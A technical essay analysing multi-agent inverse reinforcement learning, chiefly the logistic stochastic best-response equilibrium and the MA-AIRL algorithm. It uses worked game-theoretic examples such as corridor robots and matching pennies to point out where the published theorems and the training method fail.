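- The value of a joint action is Qᵢ(s, a) = rᵢ(s, a) + E[Vᵢ(s′, a′₋ᵢ)]. Here Vᵢ belongs to the next step, and the expectation is over the next state s′ and the other agents' actions there, a′₋ᵢ, drawn from the joint policy for that state. At the last step, only the reward remains.
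- The value of a state, given the others' actions, is Vᵢ(s, a₋ᵢ) = log Σ exp Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ), summed over the agent's own actions.
- The joint policy π(a | s) is the stationary distribution of the turn-taking chain with Qᵢ(s, a) as the payoffs.

For other values of λ, one multiplies Q by λ inside the exponential and divides the logarithm by λ. With a single agent, this is the maximum causal entropy recursion. With several agents, the value of a state also depends on the other agents' actions, because each agent chooses as if it could see them.

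For example, suppose the robots go on to a second corridor if they pass each other and stop if they block each other. At λ = 4, the second corridor is worth (1/4) log(e⁴ + 1) ≈ 1.005 to each robot, whichever side its partner takes. Passing in the first corridor is therefore worth about 2.005 and blocking is worth 0, so the robots pass there with probability 1/(1 + exp(−4 × 2.005)) ≈ 0.9997. Once the later policies are fixed, each state has one stationary distribution, so the sequence of joint policies is unique for a given update order.

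The appendix to Yu and colleagues' paper mistakenly counts an entropy term twice. Its formula for Q adds the entropy of the agent's next action to V, but V already includes that entropy, because the log of the sum of exponentials equals the expected Q under the softmax plus the softmax's entropy. Suppose a single agent with λ = 1 can either take a reward of 1 or move to a state with two interchangeable actions worth 0. The second option is worth log 2 ≈ 0.69, so the agent should choose it about 42% of the time. Counting the entropy twice raises the option's value to 1.39 and its probability to about 60%. The definition in the main text and the objective from which the appendix derives the formula both count the entropy once. The mistake does not affect MA-AIRL, which never computes this recursion.

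### When the softmaxes fit one joint distribution

The LSBRE is a unique joint policy, but its conditional distribution for agent i's action given the others' actions may differ from the softmax Pᵢ used to produce it. The two agree for every agent if the softmaxes are compatible, meaning that one joint distribution has all of them as its conditional distributions. The LSBRE is then that joint distribution, and the turn-taking chain is a Gibbs sampler, which samples from a joint distribution by redrawing one variable at a time.

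The softmaxes are compatible exactly when the game is an exact potential game. In such a game there is a single function Φ(a), the potential, that tracks everyone's incentives: whenever one agent alone changes its action, its payoff changes by the same amount as Φ. Both directions of the proof are short:

- If Φ exists, let π(a) = exp(λΦ(a))/Z, where Z sums exp(λΦ) over all joint actions. When agent i alone changes its action, π changes by a factor of exp(λ × the change in Φ), which is also exp(λ × the change in agent i's payoff). Its conditional distribution is therefore the softmax Pᵢ.
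- If some joint distribution π has every Pᵢ as a conditional, then log π changes by λ times agent i's payoff change whenever agent i alone changes its action. The function (log π)/λ is therefore a potential.

Auletta and colleagues give the first direction, in which the LSBRE has a closed form. In a Markov game, the condition applies separately at each state and time step, with Q as the payoffs.

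The corridor is an exact potential game with Φ = 1 for passing and Φ = 0 for blocking, and the formula reproduces the probabilities of 0.491 for each passing outcome and 0.009 for each blocking outcome. If the reward for passing on the right is 1.1 instead, Φ = 1.1 for "both right". At λ = 4, the LSBRE gives "both right" a probability of 0.59 and "both left" a probability of 0.40.

As λ grows, the LSBRE concentrates on the joint actions with the highest potential, which are not always the ones with the highest payoffs. Suppose two hunters get 4 each if both hunt stag, a lone stag hunter gets nothing, and anyone who hunts hare gets 3. A hunter who switches alone loses 1 from "both stag" and 3 from "both hare", so the potential is 1 for "both stag", 3 for "both hare" and 0 otherwise. At λ = 1, the LSBRE gives "both hare" a probability of 0.81 and "both stag" 0.11, and at λ = 4 "both hare" has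 more than 0.999. Auletta and colleagues credit the general result for two-player, two-action coordination games to Blume, who showed that the chain ends up near the risk-dominant equilibrium, where a player loses more by deviating alone. If real hunters reliably hunted stag together, the LSBRE likelihood would be higher for rewards that made hunting stag less risky than it really was.

In potential games the order of turns does not affect the stationary distribution, and neither does choosing the next agent at random with unequal probabilities, as *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* (2011) points out. But the distribution has a different form, even for potential games, if all agents re-draw at once, the case treated in *Logit Dynamics with Concurrent Updates for Local-Interaction Games* (2012). If both robots in the corridor respond simultaneously to each other's previous side, they usually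 both switch when they are on different sides, and so block each other again. All four joint actions then have a long-run probability of 1/4, so the robots pass only half the time.

### How often the condition holds

In a two-agent game, suppose each agent has two actions and the agents switch in turn until both are back where they started. The game has a potential only if the payoff changes of the switching agents sum to zero around every such loop. In the corridor, starting from "both left", robot 1's switch lowers its payoff by 1, robot 2's switch raises its own by 1, robot 1's switch back lowers its payoff by 1, and robot 2's switch back raises its own by 1, so the total is zero.

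Every one-shot game in which the agents share a reward passes the test, because the shared reward is a potential. So does every symmetric two-player game with two actions each, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma or Chicken. But the test requires exact equalities, so a game with random payoffs would almost certainly fail it. A two-player zero-sum game passes only if player 1's payoff is the sum of a term that depends only on its own action and a term that depends only on player 2's. Neither player's best action then depends on what the other does.

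Yu and colleagues give shared rewards as one case in which the conditionals are compatible, and they extend the argument to Markov games. Their argument is correct at the last time step but can fail earlier, because each agent's value includes only the entropy of its own actions. Suppose that two agents each choose one of two sides and always receive a reward of zero. If they choose the same side, they move to a state where agent 1 has two interchangeable actions and agent 2 has only one. Otherwise the game ends. Matching adds (log 2)/λ in future entropy to agent 1's value, so agent 1 matches with probability 2/3 when it re-draws its action. Agent 2 gains nothing from matching, so it chooses each side with probability 1/2. The agents therefore match half the time if agent 2 re-draws last, but two-thirds of the time if agent 1 does. Giving both agents the entropy of the joint action instead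 would restore compatibility, because their Q values would then be equal at every step.

A turn-taking chain with incompatible conditionals is a pseudo-Gibbs sampler. Each update order has one stationary distribution, but different orders can have different ones. Heckerman and colleagues illustrate this with two variables, X and Y, where X's conditional depends on Y but Y's does not depend on X. Re-drawing Y last makes them independent, while re-drawing X last may leave them dependent. After a full round, only the last agent to re-draw is certain to have its softmax as its conditional distribution, because other agents' actions may have changed after the earlier agents' turns. The LSBRE of such a game therefore depends on the numbering of the agents, which is not a property of the rewards.

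### Theorem 1: each agent's conditional as an optimum

Yu and colleagues use their first theorem to connect LSBRE with maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. The theorem takes one agent at a time. It fixes the transition rule and the other agents' policies π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s), and lets only agent i's conditional policy π̂ᵢ(aᵢ | a₋ᵢ, s) vary. Two distributions over trajectories then enter:

- p̂(τ) is the actual distribution when agent i follows π̂ᵢ.
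- p̃(τ) is a target distribution, proportional to exp(agent i's total reward) times the same transition probabilities and the same policies of the others.

According to the theorem, agent i's conditional distribution in the LSBRE is the π̂ᵢ that minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from p̂ to p̃. This divergence is the average of log p̂ − log p̃ over trajectories drawn from p̂, and it is zero only if p̂ and p̃ are the same.

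In this average the transition probabilities and the others' policies cancel, leaving a constant minus the expected value of Σ [rᵢ(s, a) − log π̂ᵢ(aᵢ | a₋ᵢ, s)], summed over time steps. Minimising the divergence therefore means maximising agent i's expected reward plus the entropy of its action given the others' actions. At the last step, for each combination of the others' actions, this objective equals Vᵢ(s, a₋ᵢ) minus the KL divergence from π̂ᵢ to the softmax. The softmax is therefore the best choice, and the same argument applies at the previous step, with Vᵢ as the value passed back. Because p̂ uses the true transition probabilities, the recursion uses the plain expectation of the next value and avoids the optimism about random outcomes described earlier.

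The derivation correctly shows that the softmaxes are optimal, but the theorem is about the conditional distributions of the LSBRE, which equal the softmaxes only if the game at each step is a potential game. Yu and colleagues' proof ends by equating the optimum with the distributions used to produce the LSBRE, without showing that these are the LSBRE's conditional distributions. The softmax is also the best policy only for an agent that can condition on the others' actions. Agents in a Markov game move simultaneously, so they cannot do this without a signal.

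### Theorem 2: pseudolikelihood in place of likelihood

To compare rewards, we would like to maximise the probability of the logged joint actions under the LSBRE. Yu and colleagues call this intractable because the stationary joint policy has no closed form in general. Even in a potential game, which does have one, the normalising constant Z sums over every joint action. With ten agents and five actions each, that sum has 9,765,625 terms. Bergerson's 2021 review, by contrast, describes LSBRE as explicitly defining tractable joint strategies.

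The pseudolikelihood avoids this sum. Following Besag (1975), Yu and colleagues replace the joint probability of each logged action with the product of the agents' conditional probabilities:

π(a | s) is replaced by P₁(a₁ | a₋₁, s) × … × P_N(a_N | a₋N, s).

Each factor requires a sum over only one agent's actions, so the sums for the ten agents have 50 terms in total instead of nearly ten million. At steps before the last, the factors still depend on future values, which the learner cannot compute without the transition rule. MA-AIRL therefore optimises an approximation based on the target distributions of Theorem 1, using a discriminator for each agent.

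Theorem 2 states that the pseudolikelihood is consistent. If the demonstrations are independent draws from an LSBRE, then as their number grows, there is a point where the gradient of the log-pseudolikelihood is zero and which approaches the maximiser of the joint likelihood. Yu and colleagues prove this for one-shot games and say that it extends to Markov games by induction. With unlimited data, the gradient with respect to agent i's reward parameters ωᵢ is

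Σ p(a₋ᵢ) Σ [p(aᵢ | a₋ᵢ) − Pᵢ(aᵢ | a₋ᵢ; ωᵢ)] ∂rᵢ(a)/∂ωᵢ,

where the outer sum runs over the others' actions and the inner one over agent i's own. Here p is the distribution of the data, and Pᵢ is the softmax under the candidate reward. The gradient compares how often agent i actually takes each action, given what the others do, with how often it should under that reward.

The proof relies on the two terms in the bracket being equal at the true parameters, which makes the gradient zero. They are equal if the conditionals are compatible, as they are in the corridor. In data from the corridor's LSBRE at λ = 4, a robot matches its partner 98.2% of the time. The fitted softmax has the same odds when λ times the payoff difference is log(0.982/0.018) ≈ 4, which gives the correct difference of 1. In an incompatible game, the stationary distribution's conditional p(aᵢ | a₋ᵢ) can differ from the softmax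 Pᵢ, so the bracket need not be zero.

Even in a compatible game, the pseudolikelihood can behave differently from the joint likelihood on limited data. Under both the matching reward and the keep-left reward, a robot whose partner goes left also goes left with probability 0.982. The ten "both left" meetings therefore have a pseudolikelihood of 0.982²⁰ ≈ 0.70 under either reward, whereas their joint likelihood is 850 times higher under the keep-left reward. The pseudolikelihood could distinguish the two rewards only if the data included meetings in which a robot went right. Such meetings are common in data from the LSBRE of the matching reward but may be missing from the log of a real pair with a settled habit.

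The theorem also requires the demonstrators to follow an LSBRE. Suppose the robots instead play the QRE of the matching game in which each independently keeps left with probability 0.979. With enough data, an observer will find that robot 1 goes left 97.9% of the time whether robot 2 goes left or right. The pseudolikelihood estimate of the reward is then about 0.96 higher for left than for right, whatever the other robot does. This estimate explains the behaviour as a preference for left and includes no reward for passing, although the robots are actually rewarded only for passing.

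### Matching pennies

Matching pennies shows how incompatibility affects the estimates. Two agents each choose heads or tails. Agent 1 gets 1 if they match and −1 if they do not, and agent 2 gets the opposite. The loop test starts from a match, and the agents take turns switching, with agent 2 going first. Each of the four switches raises the switching agent's payoff by 2, so the gains total 8 rather than 0 and the game has no potential.

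The calculation at λ = 1 has three steps:

1. On its turn, agent 1 matches agent 2's current action with probability e/(e + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.881. On its turn, agent 2 mismatches agent 1's current action with the same probability.
2. Suppose that agent 2 re-draws last in each round. The joint action at the end of the round is then a mismatch with probability 0.881, whatever happened before. By symmetry, each agent shows heads half the time, so the two mismatches have a probability of 0.44 each and the two matches 0.06 each.
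3. In data from this distribution, agent 1 matches agent 2 only 11.9% of the time. The pseudolikelihood estimate of what agent 1 gains by matching is log(0.119/0.881) ≈ −2, while the true value is +2.

Agent 2's estimate is correct, because it re-drew last. The table gives the results for other orders.

| Who re-draws last | Probability of a match | Agent 1's estimated gain from matching (true value +2) | Agent 2's estimated gain from matching (true value −2) |
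|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 2 | 0.119 | −2 | −2 |
| Agent 1 | 0.881 | +2 | +2 |
| Random order | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The last row uses a result of Auletta and colleagues, who show that the stationary distribution of matching pennies is uniform for every λ when a randomly chosen agent re-draws its action at each turn. The chain arrives at the joint action "both heads" with probability 1/2 if it was already there, 0.881/2 if only agent 1 was showing tails, and 0.119/2 if only agent 2 was. These probabilities add up to 1, as do those for each of the other three joint actions, so a uniform distribution stays uniform.

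More data does not help, because the estimates converge to these values. The calculation also assumes the most favourable conditions, with data drawn exactly from the LSBRE and the true reward among the candidates. Both theorems fail for agent 1 when agent 2 re-draws last. If agent 1's reward is ω for a match and −ω otherwise, the gradient at the true ω = 1 is about −1.52 instead of zero. Agent 1's conditional distribution in the LSBRE is not the optimum that Theorem 1 describes, because its expected reward plus entropy is about −0.40, compared with 1.13 for the softmax.

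The exact joint likelihood would not recover agent 1's reward in this example either. The distribution after agent 2's turn is the same for every value of ω, so the log contains no information about how much agent 1 wants to match. An analyst would at least notice the problem with the joint likelihood because it is flat in ω, whereas the pseudolikelihood has a clear maximum at the wrong value.

The two agents' estimated gains are equal in every row of the table because the fitted conditional distributions are compatible. If the candidate rewards are flexible enough, maximising the pseudolikelihood in a one-shot game fits each agent's conditional distribution exactly. These conditionals all come from the joint distribution of the data, so the fitted game always has a potential, whatever the true game is. A flexible fit therefore cannot produce a game like matching pennies, in which one agent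 wants to match and the other wants to mismatch.

Incompatibility also distorts the values used at earlier time steps. In matching pennies, the recursion gives each agent a value of log(e + e⁻¹) ≈ 1.13, the sum of an expected reward of 0.76 and an entropy of 0.37. Both expected rewards are positive even though the agents' rewards always add up to zero, because each value is calculated as if its agent chose after seeing the other's action. The definition in Yu and colleagues' main text avoids this by averaging over the joint policy, but the optimisation in Theorem 1 requires different values.

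### Nearly compatible conditionals

Yu and colleagues recognise that the agents' conditionals may be incompatible. They argue that the pseudo-Gibbs sampler still works well asymptotically when the conditionals are learned from a large enough dataset, because the conditionals of its stationary distribution are then nearly consistent with those used for sampling. They cite work on dependency networks for this and add that theoretical bounds are available under some conditions.

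A dependency network is a collection of predictive models, one for each variable given the others, that a Gibbs sampler combines into a joint distribution. Heckerman and colleagues fit each model separately, so the models are usually inconsistent with one another, but they all approximate conditionals of the distribution that generated the data. With unlimited data and the right model class, the inconsistency disappears. For finite data, Heckerman and colleagues report an argument by Hofmann that small errors in the conditionals lead to small errors in the joint distribution. They also found on several real datasets that dependency networks gave joint distributions similar to those of Bayesian networks, whose conditionals are consistent by construction.

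This theory covers conditionals that are slight distortions of a true joint distribution. In LSBRE, the conditionals come from the rewards, and in matching pennies there is no such joint distribution, because the agents' softmaxes contradict each other even when they are known exactly. The reply is right that conditionals learned from data the chain produces will be consistent. In matching pennies with agent 2 updated last, both learned conditionals give a mismatch a probability of 0.881. But inverse reinforcement learning aims to recover the reward, and the reward that explains agent 1's learned conditional is the wrong one.

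Dependency-network theory supports LSBRE for games that are close to potential games. Suppose passing is worth 1 to the first robot but only 0.9 to the second, and the second re-draws last. The robots then match with the probability given by the second robot's softmax, and the pseudolikelihood gives 0.9 as the value of passing for both. The estimate for the first robot is off by 0.1, the difference between the two robots' incentives. The error of 4 in matching pennies is also the difference in incentives, since agent 1 gains 2 by matching and agent 2 loses 2.

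## How does the adversarial algorithm learn the rewards?

MA-AIRL trains one classifier per agent to distinguish demonstrated behaviour from behaviour that the learned policies generate. Each classifier is a function of the agent's reward and the probability that its policy assigns to each action. The policy is known, so training the classifier fits the reward. The method was developed for single agents, where it replaces the partition function Z with samples from a learned policy.

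The multi-agent algorithm trains policies that choose actions independently, whereas in the previous section's theory each agent responds to the others' current actions. If these policies match the demonstrations, the function learned for each agent no longer depends on the others' current actions.

### Estimating the partition function by sampling

The partition function Z sums exp(R(τ)) over all possible trajectories τ, where R(τ) is the total reward. Importance sampling estimates this sum from a limited number of trajectories. One draws them from some known distribution q and divides each term by the probability of drawing it:

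Z = Σ exp(R(τ)) = E[exp(R(τ)) / q(τ)], with τ drawn from q.

The estimate is correct on average for any q that can produce every trajectory, but its accuracy depends heavily on q. In the example of the robot whose programmed partner always keeps left, ten meetings with a reward of log 4 for each pass give Z = 5¹⁰. If q gives each side probability 0.5, an estimate from a single trajectory has a standard deviation of about 4.5 times Z. With a hundred meetings, it is nearly five million times the new Z. If q instead gives keeping left probability 0.8, every trajectory gives exactly Z, because exp(R)/q is the same for all of them.

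The ideal q is therefore proportional to exp(R), which is the behaviour that the reward predicts. Nobody can sample from it without first solving the problem, but a policy can learn to approximate it. Guided cost learning (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) alternates between improving the reward, using the current estimate of Z, and moving q towards exp(R)/Z by minimising the KL divergence between them. As in Theorem 1, the transition probabilities cancel and minimising the divergence amounts to maximising expected reward plus entropy, so the learner only needs to run the policy in the environment.

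Early in training, q may rarely produce the trajectories that contribute most to Z. The demonstrations should be among those trajectories, so guided cost learning adds them to the samples from q and computes the importance weights from the density of the resulting mixture.

### A classifier that contains the reward

*A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) showed that guided cost learning is equivalent to a form of generative adversarial training, in which a generator produces samples and a discriminator estimates the probability D that a sample is real. If real samples have density p and generated ones have density q, and both are equally common, the best possible discriminator is D = p/(p + q).

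An ordinary discriminator is a neural network that outputs D directly. When q is known, the network only has to estimate p. Finn and colleagues replace p with the maximum-entropy model exp(R)/Z:

D(τ) = (exp(R(τ))/Z) / (exp(R(τ))/Z + q(τ)).

The log-odds of this classifier are R(τ) − log Z − log q(τ), so training it is a logistic regression with a known offset, −log q(τ). Finn and colleagues prove three results about it:

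- The value of Z that minimises the discriminator's loss is the importance-sampling estimate from an equal mixture of demonstrations and generated trajectories.
- At that value, the gradient of the loss with respect to the reward parameters equals the gradient of the maximum-entropy objective, provided one treats the importance weights as constants.
- If the generator maximises log D − log(1 − D), it maximises expected total reward plus entropy, up to the constant log Z.

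Training the discriminator therefore fits the reward, and training the generator improves the sampler. The discriminator is best when exp(R)/Z equals p, so the best R is the same for every q. Finn and colleagues suggest that this may make training more stable.

In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) implemented a method that classifies whole trajectories and found that it worked badly. On a simulated four-legged robot, it scored 461, compared with 1,538 for the expert. They attribute this to high variance and to a discriminator that easily overfits. Their algorithm, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), classifies single steps instead and scored 1,239.

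### From trajectories to single steps

AIRL's discriminator has the same form, with a learned function f(s, a) in place of the total reward and the policy's action probability in place of the trajectory's:

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + q(a | s)).

Dividing D by 1 − D gives exp(f)/q, so the signal that trains the policy is

log D − log(1 − D) = f(s, a) − log q(a | s).

Summed over a trajectory and averaged, this is the expected total of f plus the policy's entropy. (The background section of the paper prints the signal with its sign reversed, but the algorithm and the appendix have it right.)

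The discriminator's parameters follow the gradient of its log-likelihood, which is the average of (1 − D) ∂f over the demonstrations minus the average of D ∂f over generated steps. Each update raises f on demonstrated steps, especially those that the classifier takes for generated ones, and lowers it on generated steps that the classifier takes for real. Once generated and demonstrated behaviour match, no classifier can do better than D = 1/2. Then exp(f) = q(a | s), and since q has become the expert's policy π_E, the optimum is

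f(s, a) = log π_E(a | s).

In the example with the programmed partner, the robot kept left in 8 of 10 meetings, so f tends to log 0.8 ≈ −0.22 for left and log 0.2 ≈ −1.61 for right. The difference is log 4 ≈ 1.39, which is also the maximum-likelihood estimate of the reward for passing. An action the expert never takes would have f = −∞. *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (AIRL)*, a documentation page for the imitation library, accordingly requires a stochastic expert policy.

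When the task has more than one step, log π_E is no longer the reward. For an expert with λ = 1, it equals the advantage Q(s, a) − V(s), which is the value of the action minus the soft value of the state. Suppose an agent chooses between two doors, each with a reward of zero, and then collects 2 behind door A or 0 behind door B. It chooses A with probability e²/(e² + 1) ≈ 0.88, so f tends to −0.13 for A and −2.13 for B, even though the two doors have the same reward.

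Fu and colleagues argue in their appendix that the discriminator's gradient matches the gradient of the maximum-entropy likelihood once the policy is optimal for f. In problems with several steps, this is true only if exp(f) also sums to one over the actions in each state, which makes f the logarithm of a policy. The true reward in the door example does not meet this condition. If f = 0 for both doors and the policy is identical to the expert's, D is 0.53 for A and 0.89 for B. The correct value is 1/2 for both, so further training would move f away from the true reward.

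### Separating the reward from the value function

To recover a reward from the advantage, Fu and colleagues give f an internal structure:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The function g is meant to be the reward, and h is a function of the state that can absorb the state's value. The last two terms are potential shaping, which leaves optimal behaviour unchanged because nearly all of it cancels along a trajectory. In the door example with γ = 1, we can set g = 0 for both doors, h = log(e² + 1) ≈ 2.13 at the start, h = 2 in the room behind door A, and h = 0 in the room behind door B. This gives f = 0 + 2 − 2.13 = −0.13 for A and f = 0 + 0 − 2.13 = −2.13 for B, as required.

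However, g = f with h = 0 fits equally well. Restricting g to depend only on the state removes this second solution, because g must then be the same for both doors. The difference between the doors must come from h, so the rewards in the two rooms must differ by 2. Fu and colleagues tested both versions in small random environments with 16 states, where only actions taken in one state gave a reward. The state-only g recovered the true reward up to a constant, while a g that also depended on the action recovered a shaped advantage. Fu and colleagues prove the state-only result for deterministic transitions and a true reward that depends only on the state, and argue from it that such rewards transfer to changed environments.

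MA-AIRL adopts the split but lets g depend on actions. Nothing in the discriminator's objective then favours the true reward over the advantage.

### MA-GAIL

MA-AIRL's direct predecessor is MA-GAIL, which Song, Ren and colleagues derived from Nash equilibrium in *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018). MA-GAIL extends GAIL, Ho and Ermon's 2016 single-agent method, which trains a policy against an ordinary discriminator.

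Song and colleagues start from a formulation of Nash equilibrium as a constrained optimisation problem. Each agent i has a value vᵢ(s) for each state, and the constraints require that no action has a higher expected return than this value, given the other agents' policies. The objective sums the gaps between the values and the policies' expected returns. When the constraints hold, this sum is never negative, and it is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium.

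They then move the constraints into the objective with Lagrange multipliers, one for each possible sequence of states and own actions. If the multipliers are the probabilities that these sequences would occur when agent i alone switches from π* to π, then for long sequences the objective tends to

Σᵢ (E[rᵢ | πᵢ, π*₋ᵢ] − E[rᵢ | π*]).

This is the sum of what each agent would gain by deviating alone. Multi-agent IRL can then look for rewards under which agents lose as much as possible by deviating in this way from the experts' policies, subject to a penalty ψ on the rewards. The choice of ψ determines the learning algorithm, and one choice leads to adversarial training.

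The ambiguity about equilibria remains in the derivation. Song and colleagues select the Nash equilibrium with the highest causal entropy and assume that it is unique, noting that the set of Nash equilibria is not always convex. In the corridor, this rule selects the equilibrium in which the robots toss coins, so the reward for passing would not explain a pair of robots that always keeps left. The derivation also compares each agent's learned policy with its expert policy while the other agents follow their expert policies. Since the learner cannot run the expert policies, MA-GAIL trains all agents together and compares the behaviour they generate with the demonstrations.

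In the general version, each agent has its own discriminator Dᵢ(s, aᵢ), which classifies the state and that agent's action as generated or demonstrated. Song and colleagues label generated behaviour 1 and demonstrations 0, the opposite of AIRL. They use a shared reward for fully cooperative agents. For two agents with opposite rewards, they pair each learned policy with the opposing expert's trajectories.

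At convergence, an ordinary discriminator provides no information about the reward. When generated and demonstrated behaviour have the same distribution, the optimal discriminator outputs 0.5 for every state and action, and a constant reward would make all policies equally good.

AIRL's discriminator also outputs 0.5 at convergence, but it computes that output from f and the known q, so f can still be extracted. Yu and colleagues add that MA-GAIL's training signal becomes less informative towards the end of training, which could make its policies less robust. AIRL's signal, f − log q, also becomes zero for every action once behaviour matches, but it responds immediately if the policy then drifts. Suppose the robot that should keep left 80% of the time starts to do so 90% of the time. With f unchanged, the signal becomes log(0.8/0.9) ≈ −0.12 for left and log(0.2/0.1) ≈ 0.69 for right, which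 pushes the policy back. MA-GAIL's discriminator continues to output 0.5 until it is trained further on the changed behaviour.

### MA-AIRL's training loop

MA-AIRL gives each agent i a policy qᵢ(aᵢ | s), a reward estimator gᵢ and a potential hᵢ. The last two make up fᵢ, as in AIRL, and the agent's discriminator is

Dᵢ(s, a) = exp(fᵢ(s, a)) / (exp(fᵢ(s, a)) + qᵢ(aᵢ | s)),

where a is the joint action.

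Training starts with behaviour cloning, which fits each policy to the demonstrated actions by supervised learning. Yu and colleagues do this to reduce the amount of exploration needed. Cloning is often insufficient by itself because, as Finn and colleagues explain, a small mistake takes the agent into states that are rare in the demonstrations, where it makes further mistakes. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

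1. Run the current policies together and record the states and joint actions.
2. Draw samples from these recordings and from the demonstrations.
3. For each agent, adjust gᵢ and hᵢ to increase log Dᵢ on the demonstrations and log(1 − Dᵢ) on the generated samples.
4. For each agent, compute a reward for every generated step and update the policy by reinforcement learning.

The output is the set of learned policies and the functions gᵢ.

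In step 4 of the pseudocode, the reward can be either gᵢ or log Dᵢ − log(1 − Dᵢ). The second option equals fᵢ − log qᵢ, which includes the entropy bonus that the theory requires. If gᵢ is used instead, the reinforcement learning algorithm has to add the bonus. Without the bonus, a robot with g = log 0.8 for left and log 0.2 for right would learn to keep left every time, and its behaviour would no longer match the demonstrations.

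The algorithm updates the policies with MACK, a multi-agent version of ACKTR that Song and colleagues developed for MA-GAIL. In this actor-critic method, each policy (the actor) learns with the help of an estimate of expected return (the critic). If the return after an action is higher than the critic's prediction, the update makes that action more probable. MACK uses natural gradients, which measure the size of a step by how much it changes the policy's behaviour, and it uses Kronecker products to approximate the matrix that these gradients require.

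Each critic in MACK receives the other agents' actions during training. This reduces the noise that those actions add to the return without biasing the update, because the agents choose independently in each state. The policies do not use this information, so each agent can act without it after training. *Scalable Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Actor-Attention-Critic* (2020) argues that such critics may scale poorly unless carefully designed, because the space of joint observations and actions grows exponentially with the number of agents.

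Yu and colleagues describe the input to each discriminator inconsistently. In their training objective, fᵢ takes the joint action, but in their pseudocode, Dᵢ(s, aᵢ, s′) and gᵢ(s, aᵢ) take only the agent's own action. The paper does not make clear which version they ran, and the multi-agent-irl folder of their released code is the place to check. The choice can change both the learned rewards and policies.

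### Independent policies in place of conditional ones

MA-AIRL uses policies qᵢ(aᵢ | s) in place of Theorem 1's conditional policies π̂ᵢ(aᵢ | a₋ᵢ, s). The agents' actions are then independent given the state, so these policies cannot represent an LSBRE with correlated actions, such as the one in the corridor.

Independence also makes the importance sampling less accurate. Suppose robot 2 uses each side of the corridor equally often and we estimate robot 1's partition function, which at λ = 4 is e⁴ + 1 ≈ 55.6 per meeting. A sampler that draws robot 1's action from the softmax given robot 2's action estimates it without error. The best independent sampler chooses each side with probability 1/2, and its estimate from one meeting has a standard deviation of 96% of the true value. Over ten meetings, the standard deviation is about 27 times the true value. The estimate is unbiased, so more samples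 would reduce this error.

More samples cannot change what the discriminators learn at their optimum. Let p_E(s, a) be the frequency of state s and joint action a in the demonstrations, and let d(s) be the frequency of the state in generated behaviour. The frequency of the joint action in generated behaviour is then d(s) q₁(a₁ | s) × … × q_N(a_N | s). A fully flexible discriminator that receives the joint action reaches its optimum when its odds equal the ratio of the two frequencies:

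exp(fᵢ(s, a)) / qᵢ(aᵢ | s) = p_E(s, a) / (d(s) q₁(a₁ | s) × … × q_N(a_N | s)).

Once generated and demonstrated behaviour match, the right-hand side is 1, and therefore

fᵢ(s, a) = log qᵢ(aᵢ | s).

In each state, fᵢ gives agent i's action a score that does not depend on the other agents' actions, even though the discriminator receives them.

Before behaviour matches, we can multiply both sides of the first equation by qᵢ(aᵢ | s). Agent i's own policy then cancels on the right, leaving a denominator that does not depend on aᵢ. So with the state and the others' actions fixed, the differences in fᵢ between agent i's actions equal the differences in log π_E(aᵢ | a₋ᵢ, s), the expert's conditional log-probabilities. In a one-shot game, maximising the pseudolikelihood with a flexible reward would give the same differences, so both methods make the same errors in games such as matching pennies.

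The learned policies can match the demonstrations only if the demonstrated actions are independent given the state. When the conditionals are compatible, the actions in an LSBRE are independent in this way only if no agent's incentives depend on the others' current actions. Yu and colleagues assume that the experts follow an LSBRE and state that, at the optimum, q approximates the experts' policy and f its advantage. If the actions in that LSBRE are correlated, the learned policies cannot match the experts' policy. In the experiments, however, they trained the experts with multi-agent ACKTR as well, so the demonstrations came from independent policies.

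The corridor at λ = 4 shows how the outcome depends on the demonstrations and the discriminator's input. In the table, f uses MA-AIRL's convention of λ = 1, so the correct reward for passing is 4. The results assume fully trained discriminators.

| Demonstrations | Input to the discriminator | Robot 1's learned f | Learned policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSBRE, using both sides equally | Joint action | 4 higher for matching robot 2's side | Both robots settle on one side and pass in 96% of meetings |
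| LSBRE, using both sides equally | Own action only | Same for left and right | Both robots toss coins and pass in 50% of meetings |
| QRE, each keeping left with probability 0.979 | Joint action | 3.83 higher for left, whatever robot 2 does | Same as the demonstrations |
| QRE, each keeping left with probability 0.979 | Own action only | 3.83 higher for left | Same as the demonstrations |

With LSBRE demonstrations and joint actions as input, MA-AIRL finds the correct reward but fails to reproduce the behaviour. The policies respond independently to a reward for matching, so they can only converge to one of the corridor's three QREs. Behaviour cloning initialises both policies to choose left or right with equal probability. If one robot then slightly favours left, the other's best response is to favour it by twice as much, so any small imbalance grows until both keep mostly to the same side,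 with chance determining which one.

If each discriminator receives only its own robot's action, it cannot detect that the coin-tossing robots keep blocking each other. Each robot goes left half the time in both the demonstrations and the generated behaviour, so every discriminator outputs 0.5 and training stops. MA-GAIL's general version has the same weakness. In games with more states, the next state can show whether the robots passed, and MA-AIRL's pseudocode includes the next state.

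### Reading g as a reward over joint actions

When the demonstrations come from a QRE, the learned behaviour matches them, but f, like the pseudolikelihood estimate, contains a preference for the left instead of a reward for passing. In a QRE, log qᵢ(aᵢ | s) depends on the expected return of agent i's action, averaged over the other agents' policies. Robot 1 keeps left because robot 2 usually does, and f wrongly includes robot 2's habit in robot 1's reward.

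The split into gᵢ and hᵢ does not undo this averaging. Suppose the state and joint action determine the next state, s′ = T(s, a). At an optimum where behaviour matches,

gᵢ(s, a) = log qᵢ(aᵢ | s) + hᵢ(s) − γhᵢ(T(s, a)).

Others' actions can affect gᵢ only through the last term. For any function hᵢ, some gᵢ satisfies the equation, and every such gᵢ is the reward log qᵢ(aᵢ | s) plus potential shaping. If gᵢ varies with the others' actions, that variation depends on which hᵢ training happened to find, so it is not evidence that agent i cares about what the others do. If gᵢ receives only the agent's own action, it cannot represent such a concern directly.

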